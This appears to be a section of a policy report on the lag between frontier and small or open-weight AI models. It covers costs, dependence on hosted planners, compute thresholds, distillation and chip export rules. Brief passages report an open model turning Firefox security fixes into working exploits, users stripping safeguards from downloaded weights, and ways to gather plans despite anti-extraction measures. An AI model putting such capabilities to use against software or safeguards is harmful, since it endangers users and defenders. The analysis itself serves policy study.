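In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the leading models with the best ones that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. On four measures, the small models were 6 to 12 months behind.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Index combining several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
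| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

To decide which models fit on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, Epoch AI assumed that users compress each parameter to about half a byte. Intermediate results for a text of 8,000 tokens take up about 7 gigabytes and other software takes 2, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the intermediate results to about 16 gigabytes. By the same calculation, only about 25 billion parameters would then fit, so the lag may be longer for work that needs long reasoning.

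Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since that test has no fixed set of questions to train on.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research up to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. It does include estimates for open-weight models of any size, and the largest of these models need server hardware.

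| Ability | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Models that fit on a gaming card are a subset of these, so on the same test their lag can't be shorter.

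The general figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so gaining 8 points at that pace would take nearly seven months. The lag therefore depends on how researchers measure it as well as on which ability they test.

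### Dependence on the planner's owner

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps control of the model. It can charge for use and add safeguards against misuse, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It can also refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it.

If the owner withdraws the planner, the small model performs only as well as it does alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 would drop from 41.2% on BrowseComp, the web research test, to the 19.7% it scored without its Opus advisor. A rise in the planner's price also matters when the small model is very cheap to run. In St Sauver's experiments, a Claude Sonnet plan cost about 20 times as much as running the small model, so doubling Sonnet's price would nearly double the cost of each response.

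The planner's owner can also see whatever the user sends to the planner. FLYBY-4B, the small model trained to ask for help, reveals less than most systems because it sends only its own question, not the original problem. That question can still contain confidential details.

These concerns are weaker if the planner is an open-weight model, such as Llama-3.3-70B in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Many companies can host the same model, so a customer can switch hosts if one raises its price. A large organisation can also run the planner itself.

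Stored plans fall in between. The owner of a large model can charge for writing a plan or refuse to write it, but can't take back a text file that people have already copied. GPT-5 wrote Alkiek and colleagues' medical instructions, which would work just as well if OpenAI withdrew the model. But new kinds of problems would need new plans.

Model owners can also make some collections harder to build. In October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic tried to limit the extraction of its models' reasoning by stopping users from modifying conversation history. Such a measure could make it harder to collect a library of reasoning traces like Arabzadeh and colleagues', which came from a Google model. It would probably do less to stop someone from collecting short plans, since users can ask for a plan and get it as an ordinary answer.

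### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily remove the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model of training, in which performance p depends on i, the money spent on computing:

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

Better chips improve f_h, the function that converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and better algorithms improve f_a, which converts operations into performance. Over time, a given level of performance therefore costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. More developers can reach the old level of performance, while the best-funded developers reach a higher one.

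Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, the most that GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. If the price of computation stays the same, the cost falls to about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. A company with $5 million could train a model with that capability after about 20 months, and someone with $100,000 could do it after nearly four years. By then, $100 million would buy the original developer as much as $100 billion would have bought at the start.

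Four years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months it took for leading performance to reach gaming cards. The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes people can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, companies such as Meta and LG pay for training and then release the parameters, so other people need only enough hardware to run the model.

The prices people pay to use AI show both effects. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which is the access effect. In the same data, a year of progress could raise a GPQA Diamond score from 50% to about 66% at the same cost, which is the performance effect.

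The leading developers' computing budgets are also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Part of this money goes to serving customers rather than improving models. The leading developers probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but their share is rising.

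Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, where better models can add little. This has happened on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B, which fits easily on a gaming graphics card, scores 96% with a majority vote, so no model can beat it by more than 4 percentage points. Long computer tasks are far from their ceiling: in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, the best open model passed none of them and GPT-5 passed 10%. A small model that ties with a leading one in school mathematics may therefore still be far behind it on work that takes hours.

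Even a small lead can be valuable when people compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading, where a slight advantage in speed can decide who profits, and law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. A small law firm may get better AI every year and still be at a disadvantage against a firm that can afford the best.

### Cost, privacy and local use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes several benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run them on its own computers without sending data to a provider, and can adapt them to its tasks. It can also rely on a model staying the same, because nobody else can alter or retire its copy. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records outside its network might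 have to use a local model, and could use a hosted planner only if staff first removed the confidential details.

Individuals usually won't save money by running a model at home. The $2,500 for a graphics card would buy 5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each at Haiku 5.5's price, and a home user would also have to pay for electricity and the rest of the computer. Ten thousand of those answers cost about $5. Poorer users are therefore more likely to benefit from cheap hosted models than from owning the hardware, if they have an internet connection and a company will sell to them.

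Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) states that billions of people can access open models that run on a personal computer. That is too optimistic for the models it compares, since few personal computers have a top gaming card. Phones reach far more people, but the evidence for models that run on them is weaker. Tunguz, an investor, reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o 23 months later. His comparison uses only HumanEval's short Python problems, so it provides little evidence about other work.

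Open-weight models can save much more money on large jobs. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. The two open-weight models were newer, so part of the saving comes from the general fall in prices.

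The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

Hardware could still limit how many people benefit. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by two Epoch AI researchers that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare. If demand is in fact outgrowing supply, providers may ration access or raise prices, even as each answer takes less computation.

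Users also need data to test a model on and the skill to choose a suitable model, give it good instructions and recognise its mistakes. In *SkillsBench*, models did better with instructions from human contributors but worse with instructions the models had written themselves. An institution without that skill may gain much less from the same cheap model.

### Dangerous abilities spread too

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, to appear first in the best-funded developers' models and then spread as costs fall. AISI's cybersecurity tests give an idea of how long that spread takes. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's 2025 tests,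 open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, concluded that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's finding because AISI measured how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, and the leading models had improved sharply in April 2026. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

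The risk now extends beyond simulations to real software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

A company that hosts a model can monitor how it is used, block users or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can do none of this, and users can remove the safeguards. Depending on a hosted planner is inconvenient for legitimate users, but it also offers some protection. If a small model can do something dangerous only with a leading model's help, the company hosting the leading model still has a chance to prevent it.

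The lag before cheaper models match leading ones gives defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should use their more advanced models to find and fix software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biology, where it may be much easier to design a harmful substance than a cure.

Even in cybersecurity, people disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest for software that updates itself quickly. The Firefox result supports Papadatos,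 since those attacks worked after a fix existed but before it was delivered.

### Limits based on training compute

Governments often use the amount of training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028. Regulators will have to oversee all these models or raise the threshold over time.

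Raising the threshold has a drawback. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months:

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 15

Even a fixed threshold would then miss new models with that ability, and a higher one would miss them sooner. A threshold is much better suited to finding models that are advanced for their time than to tracking a particular dangerous ability as it spreads.

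Some leading models may already need less computation than regulators expected. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A LessWrong user argues in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. A commenter points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

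Specialised models can fall far below all of these thresholds. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, or one hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon.

Training compute also leaves out methods used after training, such as longer reasoning, majority voting and plans, which can all raise a model's score. Limits based on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026, have a similar weakness, because this measure doesn't reflect help from another model. Kaplan objects that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

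For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

### Testing models together

Testing a model alone can also understate what it can do with help. On BrowseComp, Haiku 4.5 alone gets less than half the score it achieves with an advisor. Llama-3.2-1B alone fails nearly every time at writing constrained sentences, but it usually succeeds when a DisCIPL program steers it. Similarly, safeguards that are adequate for each model separately may fail to prevent misuse of models used together.

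In mathematics, however, the pair usually did worse than the planner alone, so a thorough test of the planner would often reveal at least as much ability as a test of the pair. DisCIPL is an exception because its software enforces rules that neither model can reliably follow. Stored plans also make ability harder to assess, because an evaluator may not know which ones users will add.

Evaluators can't try every combination, but they could test a small model with the strongest planner available and with a good collection of stored plans. The result would be closer to what a determined user could achieve. Current American policy seems some way from this kind of testing. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed leading models but reportedly not open ones so far. If someone used a closed planner with an open executor, the framework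 would cover the planner at most.

### Rules on distillation and chips

Distillation turns temporary help into a permanent ability, which the large model's owner can't take back.

This has become a dispute between the United States and China. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Epoch AI credits distillation for some of the progress of small open models, along with better graphics cards and growing investment in open-weight models.

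As of October 2026, the US executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou. That month, members of both parties proposed a bill to have the national standards agency, NIST, help companies counter distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Such guidance will have to deal with the possibility that a company buying thousands of plans to store for its own customers looks much like one collecting training material.

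The government has acted more directly on computing power. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting access to data centres in other countries. Under the rule, a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China needs a licence for its advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

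The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, including open-weight ones that people elsewhere use for free. It can have little effect on models people have already downloaded, especially those that run on a single graphics card. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. If licences are slow or difficult to get, expanding locally owned data centres in those countries will be harder, and users there may have to rely more on models that American companies host.
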